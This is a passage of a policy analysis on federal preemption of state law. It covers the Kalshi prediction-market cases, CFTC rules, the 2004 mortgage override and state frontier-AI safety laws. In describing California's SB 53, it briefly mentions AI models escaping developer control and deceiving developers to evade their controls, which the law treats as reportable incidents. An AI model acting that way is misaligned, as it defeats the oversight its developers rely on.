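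Roth also quoted Senator Blanche Lincoln, who told the Senate in 2010 that one purpose of the new power was to "prevent gambling through futures markets", and gave a contract on the Super Bowl as an example of what it should stop. Lincoln later joined a brief on Kalshi's side in the same case, which is a good reason to be careful with what legislators say about their own laws.

### The Ninth Circuit sides with Nevada

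In Nevada, the trial judge, Andrew Gordon, at first protected Kalshi from the state's regulators. He took a different view of the law in a later case brought by Crypto.com, and then withdrew Kalshi's protection. On 28 August 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously upheld the withdrawal for sports contracts.

Judge Ryan Nelson's opinion accepts much of Kalshi's argument. He reasoned that "exclusive" jurisdiction excludes the states, so the Act expressly preempts state regulation of swaps on a designated exchange. Following *Franklin*, he also refused to apply the presumption against preemption. The presumption therefore does little to explain the split, since the Ninth Circuit ruled for the state without it.

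Nevada won because Nelson concluded that sports contracts are probably not swaps. He wrote that people don't call a team's victory an "event" in ordinary speech. He also read "associated with" to require an inherent link to an economic consequence, since almost anything that happens will eventually affect somebody's income.

Nelson's point about the word "event" is weak, because the statute reads "event or contingency", and a victory is surely a contingency. His argument about the consequences of Kalshi's reading is much stronger. A customer at a Caesars sportsbook can make the same bet on the Raiders as a Kalshi customer. If that bet is a swap, the Caesars customer is breaking federal law by placing it outside a designated exchange. Nevada's sportsbooks took bets like this before and after Dodd-Frank, and it is hard to believe that Congress outlawed them in a bill about Wall Street without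 anyone noticing. Nelson added that courts expect clear language before they conclude that Congress gave an agency control of an industry this large.

Once sports contracts fell outside the definition, Kalshi's field argument failed too, because Nevada's rules target gambling rather than swaps. Its conflict argument relied on a federal rule requiring exchanges to give traders "impartial access", but Nelson found no evidence that excluding Nevadans would break this rule. Licensed betting companies already use location checks to keep out customers from other states. In September 2025 the CFTC itself had warned exchanges to make contingency plans in case states took action.

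The opinion also relies on Rule 40.11, which Nelson read as a flat prohibition. To show why the CFTC's failure to enforce the rule didn't help Kalshi, he imagined the company certifying a life-insurance policy as a swap and the agency doing nothing. Nobody would conclude that states had lost the power to regulate that policy. The example shows a weakness in self-certification, since an exchange could escape state law by filing a form if the agency's inaction were enough to displace that law.

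Judge Kenneth Lee agreed with most of this, and doubted that anyone would call the New York Mets' latest loss an "event". But Dodd-Frank's provision that the CFTC "may" prohibit gaming contracts troubled him, because it suggests that some of them can lawfully trade. He saw no need to resolve the question while Rule 40.11 barred all gaming contracts. The court sent Kalshi's election contracts, which Nevada also wants to stop, back to Gordon for a separate decision.

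### The Sixth Circuit goes further

In *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler*, decided on 25 September 2026, the Sixth Circuit resolved two conflicting trial court rulings, one for Ohio and one against Tennessee. Writing for a unanimous panel, Judge Julia Smith Gibbons held that Kalshi had not shown its sports contracts to be swaps, and that even if they are, the Commodity Exchange Act neither expressly nor impliedly preempts the two states' gambling laws.

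Gibbons's alternative holding matters because it rejects something the Ninth Circuit accepted. In the Ninth Circuit's states, a valid change to the definition of a swap could give Kalshi a new argument for express preemption. In Ohio and Tennessee, Kalshi would still lose under the alternative holding unless a higher court or the full Sixth Circuit overturned it.

Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC when it adopted Rule 40.11, had supported the states in that appeal. The Defiant's *Gensler Files Brief Arguing Sports Prediction Markets Fall Outside CFTC Swap Rules* reports that his position contradicted the agency's current one.

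Trial courts have also divided. By the time of the Ninth Circuit's decision, judges in Maryland and New York had ruled against Kalshi, and one in Arizona had ruled for it.

Reuters reported that the Sixth Circuit's ruling deepened the split and made Supreme Court review more likely (Stempel 2026, *US appeals court rules against Kalshi, says states can regulate prediction markets*). New Jersey had until 3 September to ask the Supreme Court to review its loss, according to the law firm Katten (2026). In October Kalshi asked the full Sixth Circuit to rehear its case (Law360, *Kalshi Seeks Full 6th Circ. Review Of Sports Contract Ruling*). A Maryland appeal was still pending in the Fourth Circuit when the Ninth Circuit ruled. The Supreme Court had not settled the question by 6 December.

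### The CFTC changes its rules

The CFTC, which once tried to keep Kalshi's election contracts off the market, now argues Kalshi's side. According to *CFTC Argues for Federal Preemption of State Gambling Law*, the agency says that Congress occupied the field of trading on designated exchanges, and that state bans conflict with exchanges' duty to give traders across the country impartial access. In April 2026 it went beyond supporting briefs and sued Arizona, Connecticut and Illinois to stop them from enforcing their gambling laws against the exchanges it supervises. Arizona had brought criminal charges against Kalshi the month before. A defendant in a state prosecution can argue preemption, but normally has to persuade the state's judges first.

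In October the CFTC issued a measure, effective on publication, that excluded state-licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap, and proposed another that would write event contracts into that definition (Tupikova 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes the aim as affirming that prediction markets are beyond the reach of states. Kalshi told the Sixth Circuit that the proposals "substantially undermine" the court's ruling.

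Excluding sportsbooks solves the Caesars problem, since their bets can't be illegal swaps if they aren't swaps. But it also means that a bet on the Raiders would be a swap on Kalshi and not at Caesars, even though the statutory definition depends on what triggers the payment, not on who sells the contract. Courts no longer have to defer to the CFTC's reading. The agency's best reply is that Congress expressly authorised further definition of the term, but any definition must stay within the statute, and two appeals courts have now read the statute to exclude sports contracts.

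The CFTC also rewrote Rule 40.11. It published its proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), in June and approved the final version on 4 December, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The new rule replaces automatic prohibition with a two-stage test. The CFTC first asks whether a contract involves a listed activity, such as gaming, and then whether the contract is contrary to the public interest.

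CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that the CFTC will weigh benefits such as hedging against the risks of manipulation and inside information. A review must begin within 10 days of a contract's listing and can last up to 90 days. The rule treats contracts on the outcome of a game differently from contracts on a single action within it, which one player can more easily fix.

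The final rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, so the old prohibition will stay in force until at least early February 2027. After that, the states can no longer argue that Kalshi's sports contracts break an existing federal rule, and the question that Lee postponed will matter. The new rule doesn't affect the holding that sports contracts aren't swaps.

The CFTC has a better claim to preempt state law than the FCC had in *Mozilla*, because it unquestionably regulates designated exchanges. But its power over sports contracts depends on the same disputed statutory definition as Kalshi's defence. If that definition doesn't cover them, the CFTC can't give itself the power by writing a new rule.

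### Which safeguards apply?

States have written their own consumer protections for sports betting since *Murphy v. NCAA* let them legalise it. Federal exchange rules developed around professional traders, so the two systems protect customers against different things.

| Subject | State-licensed sportsbook | Federally designated exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 21 in most states, 18 in a few | No federal minimum of 21, and Kalshi accepts customers at 18 |
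| Self-exclusion | Operators must honour the state's list | No federal list, only tools that an exchange chooses to offer |
| Integrity | Bans on betting by athletes and officials, and in some states on bets about individual college players | Exchanges must monitor trading and avoid contracts that are easy to manipulate, and federal law prohibits fraud and manipulation |
| Advertising | Specific limits in some states, such as on "risk-free" offers | General rules against deception, with tighter marketing rules proposed |
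| Tax | State tax on betting revenue, 51% in New York for online betting | No state betting tax if federal law displaces state gambling law |

The gap is widest for people with a gambling problem. Someone who joins New Jersey's self-exclusion list can't bet with the state's licensed apps, but federal law doesn't stop them from opening a Kalshi account. A 19-year-old, too young to bet on sports in most states, can also trade on the Super Bowl. The studies of household finances after states legalised online betting found real damage even with state safeguards, and there is little reason to expect less from a similar product with fewer safeguards.

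Federal law is stronger on some forms of cheating. The CFTC can pursue a trader anywhere in the country for manipulation or for misusing confidential information, whereas a state gaming commission mostly sees bets within its own borders. A rule the agency completed in November should help. Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026) describes the rule's reporting framework for event contracts that traders have fully paid for in advance. According to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026), exchanges must collect data on traders' identities, and the new reporting begins on 29 January 2027.

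The CFTC has also started to address protections for small traders. On 3 December it proposed rule amendments in response to what it called substantial growth in retail participation (Newsroom America 2026, *CFTC Seeks Public Comment on Rule Amendments to Strengthen Retail Trader Protections*). The amendments would tighten the rules on marketing, incentives and clearing, the process that guarantees payment between traders (Mitic 2026, *CFTC Proposes Tighter Rules for Prediction Market Trading*). The proposal came almost two years after Kalshi began selling sports contracts, and exchanges don't have to follow it until the agency finalizes it.

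### One national market or fifty?

A single market would offer better prices than fifty separate ones, because each of the fifty would have fewer traders. An exchange needs buyers and sellers at the same moment, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrows as more of them take part. A good price can also be useful to people who never trade. For example, the price of a contract on snowfall gives everyone a running forecast. A ski resort can buy the same contract to offset the cost of a poor season.

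State gambling law has threatened useful trading before. In 1905 the Chicago Board of Trade had to persuade the Supreme Court that its grain futures weren't illegal bets under Illinois law. If any state could ban a futures contract by calling it a wager, farmers' ability to insure against falling prices might depend on where they lived.

The states reply that sports contracts serve a different purpose. Nevada argues that they create a new risk, mostly for ordinary consumers, rather than reduce an existing one. Some can offset an existing risk, such as that of a shop that has promised refunds if the local team wins a championship, but hardly anyone needs insurance against a receiver scoring a touchdown. Nelson still accepted that states can't regulate true weather or interest-rate swaps on a designated exchange, so his ruling doesn't affect the ski resort's contract.

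Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia supported Nevada in the Ninth Circuit, including Utah, which bans gambling, and New Jersey, which licenses and taxes it. The two states disagree about whether betting should be legal, but each wants to decide for itself. Under a national market, both would lose that choice because of wording in a 2010 financial-reform law that few people at the time connected with sports betting.

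The argument about thin markets is also less persuasive for sports than for other subjects. Location checks can exclude residents of objecting states while everyone else trades in the same market. At the Third Circuit's hearing, New Jersey's lawyer pointed to Sporttrade, which offers event contracts in the state and complies with both state and federal rules. Kalshi would lose customers, and its prices would reflect fewer people's trades, but popular games would probably still attract plenty of traders.

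Sportsbooks have meanwhile prepared for the possibility that Kalshi is right. DraftKings and FanDuel, the two largest, launched prediction-market apps in December 2025, aimed mainly at states where they couldn't offer ordinary sports bets. If the exchanges win, a betting company will be able to choose between a state licence, which comes with a betting tax and a self-exclusion list, and federal regulation, which comes with neither. A state that raised its tax or tightened its deposit limits would then give its licensed operators another reason to move their customers to an exchange.

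## Did uniform federal rules speed or stall safety standards?

The courts haven't settled who regulates event contracts, but most of the older disputes have lasted long enough to compare. The early internet has five rows in the table below because Congress treated its problems in such different ways. The internet tax ban has no row because it displaced taxes rather than safety rules.

| Dispute | From first binding state rule to binding federal rule | Federal rule compared with state rules | What states can enforce | What happened to the harm |
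|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts on platforms | State libel law is centuries old. The first general federal duty to remove posts came in 2025, 29 years after Section 230 | Far weaker, covering only intimate images | Little over users' posts, more over platforms' own design | Disputed, with no comparison group |
| Spam | 5½ years, from Nevada's law (July 1998) to CAN-SPAM (January 2004) | Weaker than California's opt-in rule | Bans on deception, and the federal rule itself | No measurable fall in the volume of spam |
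| Children's privacy | Congress acted first, in 1998 | Same standard where states copy it | The federal rule, matching state laws and rules for teenagers | Not measured |
| Data breaches | No general federal rule 23 years after California's (July 2003) | No federal rule | Their own laws | Identity theft from breaches fell by about 6%, on one estimate |
| Net neutrality | The federal rule came first, in 2015, but ended in 2018 | No federal rule now | Their own laws | Little blocking of websites |
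| Sports betting | No federal safeguards in 26 years of PASPA or the 8 years since | No federal rule | Betting bans, or safeguards where betting is legal | Household finances worsened after legalisation |
| Driverless cars | No federal driving standard 14 years after Nevada's first rules (2012). Federal crash reporting began in 2021 | No federal rule on driving | Permits and traffic law | Waymo had about 80% fewer injury crashes than its estimate for human drivers, but the effect of regulation is unknown |
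| Stablecoins | 11½ years from New York's BitLicense (June 2015), or 4½ from its stablecoin guidance (June 2022), to January 2027 | Similar, and stronger in bankruptcy | Their own licences for smaller issuers, and some consumer law | Too early to tell |
| Other crypto assets | No general federal custody rule 11 years after the BitLicense | No federal rule | Licences and securities law | Large losses in 2022, some at state-licensed companies |
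| Event contracts | No federal match for state betting safeguards after 8 years | Weaker on problem gambling, stronger on manipulation | Depends on the federal circuit | Not yet measured |

Spam regulation came closest to a quick national rule. Congress replaced the state laws within six years of the first one, and within three months of California's opt-in law, but chose a weaker standard. Section 230 displaced state liability in 1996 and put very little in its place for decades. PASPA prevented most states from lifting their sports betting bans until 2018 but added no federal safeguards.

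Where preemption failed, no federal rule followed. Congress passed neither a breach-notification law nor the 2017 car bills, and the CLARITY Act stalled. State laws stayed in force, so people in states that had passed them kept their protection, while people elsewhere often had none. Stablecoins were the only case in which Congress adopted a standard close to an existing state one, and it left the state's version in force until the federal one was ready.

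In these disputes, Congress never removed the state rules and then promptly wrote a strong federal rule. This suggests that preemption slows standards down, but doesn't prove it.

### Why five technologies can't settle the question

Congress tends to preempt when an industry is large enough to lobby and several states have passed, or are about to pass, laws the industry dislikes. An industry with that much influence might have obtained a weak federal rule even without preemption, so the table can't separate the effect of preemption from the effect of industry influence.

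Stablecoins are also easier to regulate than self-driving cars. The central stablecoin rule is simply that issuers must hold a dollar in reserve for every dollar of coins, but nobody has yet written an objective test of how a self-driving car should respond to a police officer's hand signals. A federal driving standard would therefore probably have taken longer than a stablecoin standard, whatever Congress had done about state law.

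Researchers also measured harm in different ways: spam received at bait addresses, identity theft complaints to the FTC, gambling losses in bank records, and crashes per mile driven. These figures have no common unit, so nobody can use them to rank the five regimes.

A better test would be a federal override of state law that applied to some companies but not to their direct competitors, and mattered in only some states. A federal banking agency created almost exactly those conditions in 2004.

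### The 2004 override of state mortgage laws

North Carolina passed the first comprehensive state law against predatory mortgage lending in 1999, and by January 2007, 20 states and the District of Columbia had strong laws of this kind. These laws restricted features such as prepayment penalties, which borrowers owe if they pay off a loan early, and balloon payments, which are large sums due at the end of a loan. Some also required lenders to check that borrowers could repay. A 1994 federal statute restricted only the most expensive loans, which made up about 1% of subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit).

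In February 2004 the OCC, which regulates national banks, freed those banks and their subsidiaries from most of these state laws. Its rule, *Bank Activities and Operations; Real Estate Lending and Appraisals* (2004), identified the types of state law that would no longer apply and set two binding standards of its own. It barred banks from making consumer loans based mainly on what the collateral would fetch in a foreclosure, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay, and it prohibited unfair or deceptive practices. Otherwise the OCC relied mostly on examinations, orders to individual banks and non-binding guidelines. Independent mortgage companies, which competed with the banks for the same borrowers, still had to obey the state laws.

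Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010), in *The Preemption Effect*, studied about 1.1 million mortgages that lenders had made between 2002 and 2006 and then sold on to investors. They counted a default when a borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. For each type of lender, they compared the odds of default in states with strong laws to the odds for national banks in states without such laws. They then calculated:

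preemption effect = (national banks' relative odds after the override ÷ before) ÷ (independent lenders' relative odds after ÷ before)

The second half of the formula is meant to remove the effect of other changes in the states with strong laws, since the override didn't apply to independent lenders. The calculation also adjusted for borrowers' credit scores, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, local unemployment and house prices.

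For fixed-rate refinancing, the national banks' relative odds rose about 32%, from 0.65 before the override to about 0.86 afterwards. The independent lenders' relative odds also rose, by about 10%. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 gives a preemption effect of about 20%.

The loans changed in the same direction. In 2005 and 2006, the relative odds that one of the banks' fixed-rate refinancings had a risky feature were about 50% higher than before the override, compared with an 18% increase for independent lenders.

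### How sound is the 20% figure?

The OCC disputed this finding in *Activities of National Banks Related to Subprime Lending* (2010). The effect appeared clearly in only one of the four loan types that Ding and colleagues examined. It was close to zero for adjustable-rate refinancing, and for adjustable-rate purchase loans made in 2005 and 2006, national banks' default risk fell by more than 30% relative to independent lenders'. National banks' loans were also safer than independent lenders' in every category, before and after the override.

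The OCC also had reasonable doubts about the sample, which left out loans that ended in repayment or foreclosure before December 2006. California accounted for a quarter of its loans but only 16% of the wider mortgage market.

Ding and colleagues attributed the uneven results to differences in what the state laws covered. The laws generally restricted refinancing more than home purchases, and North Carolina's covered only refinancing, so overriding them should have affected refinancing most. This explains the results for purchase loans but not for adjustable-rate refinancing, where the 2010 report found almost no effect. *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), the later journal version, found the most robust effect in adjustable-rate refinancing. Both versions associate the override with riskier refinancing, but 20% is an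 unreliable estimate of the effect's size because the result shifted from one type of loan to another.

The OCC's wider defence was that national banks had too small a share of the market to have caused the crisis. In *Statement of John C. Dugan* (2010), the agency's head told the official inquiry that lenders subject to state law had made 72% of non-prime mortgages from 2005 to 2007. The OCC calculated that national banks had made only 10.6% of subprime loans. But the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, reported that the banks' share rose from 9% to 20% between 2004 and 2007 in states that had restricted them more strictly.

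The two sets of figures can be partly reconciled. The group used federal data that don't identify subprime loans directly, so researchers commonly count high-rate loans instead. The OCC found that a quarter of the high-rate loans made in 2006 were prime. Many independent lenders also collapsed in 2007, which would have raised the banks' share even if the banks had lent no more than before.

Dugan's figures are good evidence that preemption was not the main cause of the crisis. They are weak evidence of how national banks would have behaved under state law, which Ding and colleagues were trying to estimate. The OCC also stressed that only 22% of national banks' non-prime loans had entered foreclosure, against 25.7% for all lenders. Most of that advantage disappears among subprime loans, where the OCC's own figures were 25.9% for national banks and 26.7% for all lenders.

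Dugan told the inquiry that the crisis would have been much less severe if minimum federal standards had applied to every mortgage lender ten years earlier, and his critics agreed. His agency had replaced detailed state standards with only a few general ones, which applied only to national banks. A federal rule requiring all lenders to check that borrowers could repay high-priced loans did not take effect until October 2009, more than five years after the agency overrode the state standards.

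### How the override affected other lenders

*Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015), a working paper, used a larger sample of almost 7 million loans. It looked mainly at the terms of new mortgages rather than at defaults, so its results depend less on later changes in house prices.

The basic estimate is the change at national banks in states with strong laws minus the change at other lenders in the same county and month. Relative to other lenders, national banks became about 14 percentage points more likely to include a prepayment penalty, in a sample where about 30% of loans had one, and their borrowers' average credit score fell by about 41 points.

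National banks might have been changing their business everywhere for reasons unrelated to the override, so Di Maggio and colleagues made the same comparison in states without strong laws and subtracted the result. This reduced the estimated fall in credit scores to about 10 points, so much of the original difference probably had other causes. The estimated increase in prepayment penalties also shrank but remained statistically significant. They estimate that the override's direct effect on national banks explains about a tenth of the growth in such features.

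The paper also found that the override changed the behaviour of lenders it didn't cover. Where national banks had a large share of the local market, their competitors offered more interest-only loans and more loans with deferred repayment. State laws didn't restrict these features the way they restricted prepayment penalties, so lenders could legally use them to compete with the banks. The competitors' complex loans were also more likely to default. If this is right, the benchmark that Ding and colleagues used had become riskier, and their method would tend to understate the harm.

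The evidence on competitors is weaker than the evidence on national banks, because the banks' market share didn't vary randomly across counties. It was larger in counties with smaller populations, for example. Di Maggio and colleagues compared similar counties to reduce this problem, but they could match only on characteristics they had measured. *Partial Deregulation and Competition*, the version they published in 2019, reported the same finding and added that the competing lenders had attracted borrowers with low introductory interest rates.

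Lenders could also change regulators, as JP Morgan and HSBC did when they switched to national supervision in 2004. Di Maggio and colleagues counted both as national banks throughout, so that the switch itself wouldn't look like a change in lending. For state regulators, though, such switches are part of preemption's effect. A state that keeps a strict rule can lose companies to the federal regulator, as New York could with stablecoin issuers.

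The override would have looked much better in 2006 than after the housing bust. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2016) estimated that it increased annual lending by 11% between 2004 and 2006, with faster growth in house prices and local employment. Delinquencies fell during those years because people could borrow more easily, then rose in the bust.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 reversed part of the override. According to HousingWire's *Stripped of preemption, banks expected to roll up mortgage units*, one sentence in the 2,300-page law ended preemption for national banks' mortgage-lending subsidiaries.

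Federal oversight can also improve lending. In 2009 the Federal Reserve began checking whether mortgage companies owned by bank holding companies obeyed consumer-protection rules, but it did not check independent mortgage companies. *The Effect of Regulatory Oversight on Nonbank Mortgage Subsidiaries* (Balla, Brastow and colleagues, 2022) found that the subsidiaries' loans were more likely to default than the independents' before the change and less likely afterwards. The mortgage market had just collapsed, so some of the improvement may reflect which lenders survived.

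These studies are good evidence that removing state mortgage rules without an equally strict federal replacement made some loans riskier. None of them tested a strict, uniform federal rule, because no such rule covered borrowers.

### What Congress has usually done

Fu and Phillips-Robins, and separately Bullock, studied how Congress treated earlier technologies. They found that when Congress overrides state rules, it usually replaces them with a federal rule, limits the override to part of a subject, and divides authority with the states in stages.

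Bullock argues that nobody can tell in advance which problems a technology will create. Electricity reached American homes in the 1880s. Cities regulated it first, and states began to take over in 1907. In 1935 Congress gave a federal agency authority over wholesale sales across state lines and left retail sales to the states. A legislator in 1890 could hardly have drawn that line, because power stations then served only customers within a few miles.

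The record on federal replacements for state rules is mixed. Vehicle emissions fit the pattern well, since federal officials had already issued limits for 1968 models when Congress overrode the states in 1967. Nutrition labels fit too. Food manufacturers wanted Congress to stop a wave of state labelling bills in the late 1980s, but President George H. W. Bush's administration doubted that preemption was necessary, and state officials expected weak federal rules. The administration accepted preemption after legislators wrote strict rules and let the states enforce them.

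A federal rule can displace state law years before anyone has to follow it, as happened with labels on genetically modified food. Congress overrode Vermont's labelling law in July 2016, less than a month after it took effect. Food companies didn't have to follow the federal rule until January 2022, so shoppers had no mandatory label for more than five years. CAN-SPAM avoided such a gap because its main requirements took effect the same day it preempted state laws.

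Section 230 is an exception because Congress required so little of platforms in return for their immunity. Airline deregulation and the internet tax ban are also exceptions, but Bullock defends them as deliberate choices. When Congress decided in 1978 to end federal control over air fares and stop the states from reviving it, it could draw on 40 years of experience with that control. It had no comparable experience with online platforms in 1996.

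The claim that preemption is usually narrow is better supported, at least by the wording of statutes. The Airline Deregulation Act left in place state laws on damaged luggage and airport zoning, and CAN-SPAM preserved state bans on deception. Bullock accepts that broad preemption can be justified where federal regulation is equally broad, as it is for medical devices.

Courts can later broaden a narrow preemption clause. *Zeran* extended Section 230's protection to companies that knew about a harmful post, and the Third Circuit read a statute about futures trading to displace state gambling law. The original wording is therefore an imperfect guide to how much state law a clause will eventually displace.

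Fu and Phillips-Robins also say that a good time for preemption is after state laws have started to conflict but before they become entrenched. By then an industry may fear more state rules more than it fears a single federal one, which makes a bipartisan compromise possible. Nutrition labels and emissions both followed this course. Only Vermont was enforcing a law on genetically modified food, but Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect if enough other states joined them, and about half the states were considering similar measures. The spam laws also fit, although Congress waited until 38 states had acted.

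Congress does settle these fights in stages, but the stages can be very far apart. It added preemption to its first vehicle-emissions law after two years, but took 22 years to make its first major cut to Section 230's immunity. Lawmakers who expect to fix an override of state law later need some reason to return to it.

### The case for preempting early

Castro argues in *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong* that Congress should preempt state AI laws before it has agreed on a federal rule. As long as states can legislate, he says, advocates of strict regulation have little reason to compromise in Congress, because they can take their proposals to state legislatures that already agree with them. He thinks preemption would force everyone to negotiate in Congress.

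Waiting may also make a state's poor early choices difficult to undo, because companies design products and hire compliance staff around its rules and officials build careers enforcing them. Bullock, who opposes broad early preemption, accepts that premature regulation can have this effect.

Money-transmitter licensing is probably the best evidence for the concern about differing state rules. A company that serves the whole country still needs 49 state licences, though the states have spent years trying to make them more alike. State data-breach laws, which Congress has never managed to replace, are another example. California kept its own emissions programme in 1967 because it had one before Congress acted.

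These examples show that state rules can last a long time, but they don't show that Congress loses the power to displace them. Congress overrode Vermont's food-labeling rules within weeks, and the GENIUS Act lets a stablecoin issuer avoid state licensing despite decades of state money-transmitter law. Companies did have to pay to comply in the meantime, and small ones could least afford it. It is much less certain that bad state rules commonly become permanent, and Castro offers no data on this.

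His bargaining argument also overlooks that an industry already freed from state rules has less reason to accept a federal one. Bullock makes this point about Congress, which is under less pressure to legislate once state laws no longer conflict.

The older disputes support Bullock on this point. Congress passed the internet tax moratorium to allow time for a settlement, then made it permanent without one. After Congress displaced state rules that kept people with a record of fraud from selling certain private investments, the federal equivalent took 17 years. Section 230 didn't get platforms to negotiate either. By contrast, carmakers and food manufacturers sought national rules because they feared what the states would do next.

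Castro cites airline safety, food labelling and interstate trucking as ordinary examples of preemption. All three have extensive federal rules, so they are better evidence for national regulation than for removing state rules before federal ones exist.

He also says that early preemption wouldn't leave people unprotected, since states could still enforce general laws against fraud, discrimination and other harms. But after the 2004 mortgage override, national banks' lending became riskier even though state contract, tort and criminal law still applied to them. Borrowers could sue over a fraudulent loan after signing it, but they had lost the state lending laws that kept some dangerous loans from being offered.

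## State AI safety laws and the proposals to override them

California, New York and Illinois have already passed safety laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, so Congress can no longer preempt such laws before states write them. Colorado has a broader law about automated decisions. Since May 2025, members of Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to override laws like these, but Congress had not enacted any of the proposals by 6 December 2026.

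### What California and New York require of frontier developers

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. While the next round of bills was pending, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a shift among state legislators from liability towards transparency. Newsom signed SB 1047's successor, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it to more closely resemble California's law. They passed the amendments in early 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

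Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The laws address catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that harms many teenagers one at a time falls outside this definition.

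| Subject | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one, follow it and review it every year | Much the same |
| New models | Developers must publish a report on each one, and large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk | Much the same |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
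| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, even a lawful one, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel | No section of its own, so staff rely on the state's general labour law |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

A safety framework is a document explaining how a company tests its models for catastrophic capabilities, which results would worry it, and how it would respond. It must also cover how the company protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Both states hold each company to its own commitments rather than setting a maximum level of risk. For example, if a developer's framework promises outside testing for biological-weapons risks and the developer skips the tests, California's attorney general can seek a penalty,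 but skipping them doesn't break the law if the developer never promised them.

Companies therefore have a reason to promise little. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of Elon Musk's xAI, which complied with SB 53 by publishing a framework that covers its practices only in cursory, general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. New York's Department of Financial Services, which wrote the BitLicense, has some power to make rules under the RAISE Act, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as closely as a federal agency could.

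The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it even if no one is hurt, but only if the model does so to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

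SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports made under a future federal rule in place of state ones, provided that the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act imposes similar duties and also requires independent audits. The auditor must be competent and follow generally accepted standards, but few such standards exist for frontier AI. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient, since the act gives no agency explicit power to write rules against this.

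CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and international rules and finds an emerging consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

### Colorado's broader law

Colorado regulates the use of AI in decisions about individuals, regardless of how powerful the model is. Its original 2024 law required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Businesses complained about the cost, and the legislature postponed the start date to the end of June 2026.

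In April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's law, arguing mainly that it violated the company's freedom of speech. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law denied people equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional discrimination but permitted deliberate discrimination meant to increase diversity. Colorado agreed to hold off on enforcement, and in May its legislature replaced the law before the court had ruled on those arguments. The case is therefore little evidence of whether such a law is constitutional. Neither argument depended on federal preemption.

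The replacement, SB 26-189, drops the general duty of care and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data to make, guide or assist important decisions about people. A landlord who uses such software to screen tenants must tell applicants about it. An applicant who is turned down can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision. Developers must give their business customers the information they need to comply.

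Colorado's law can apply to a landlord or bank that has never trained a model, while SB 53 applies to only a handful of companies. A federal statute that overrides "state AI laws" would remove both, although they deal with different harms and businesses.

### The 2025 moratorium

The House of Representatives passed the broadest override in May 2025 as part of a large tax and spending bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban would have covered Colorado's original law and the frontier laws that California and New York passed later.

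The moratorium exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, criminal penalties, and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. For example, a state could still have prosecuted fraud committed with a chatbot. The moratorium included no federal safety standard to replace the state laws it would have blocked.

In the Senate, a budget bill can pass with a simple majority, but the Byrd rule excludes provisions with no real effect on federal spending or revenue. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that the Senate Commerce Committee responded by making compliance with the moratorium a condition of federal broadband grants. A state could therefore have kept its AI laws by giving up the grants.

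Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for children's safety and for people's rights over their own voice and likeness, but the exceptions would not have protected a law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn withdrew her support within days, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already opposed the moratorium. The vote shows that it had little support left, although some senators who voted to remove it may have wanted a better-drafted override.

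### The defence bill and the December 2025 order

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. President Trump called for a single federal standard. The leaders published no agreed text, so the scope, duration and exceptions of the proposed override were never clear. Members of both parties objected, and the leaders dropped the idea in early December.

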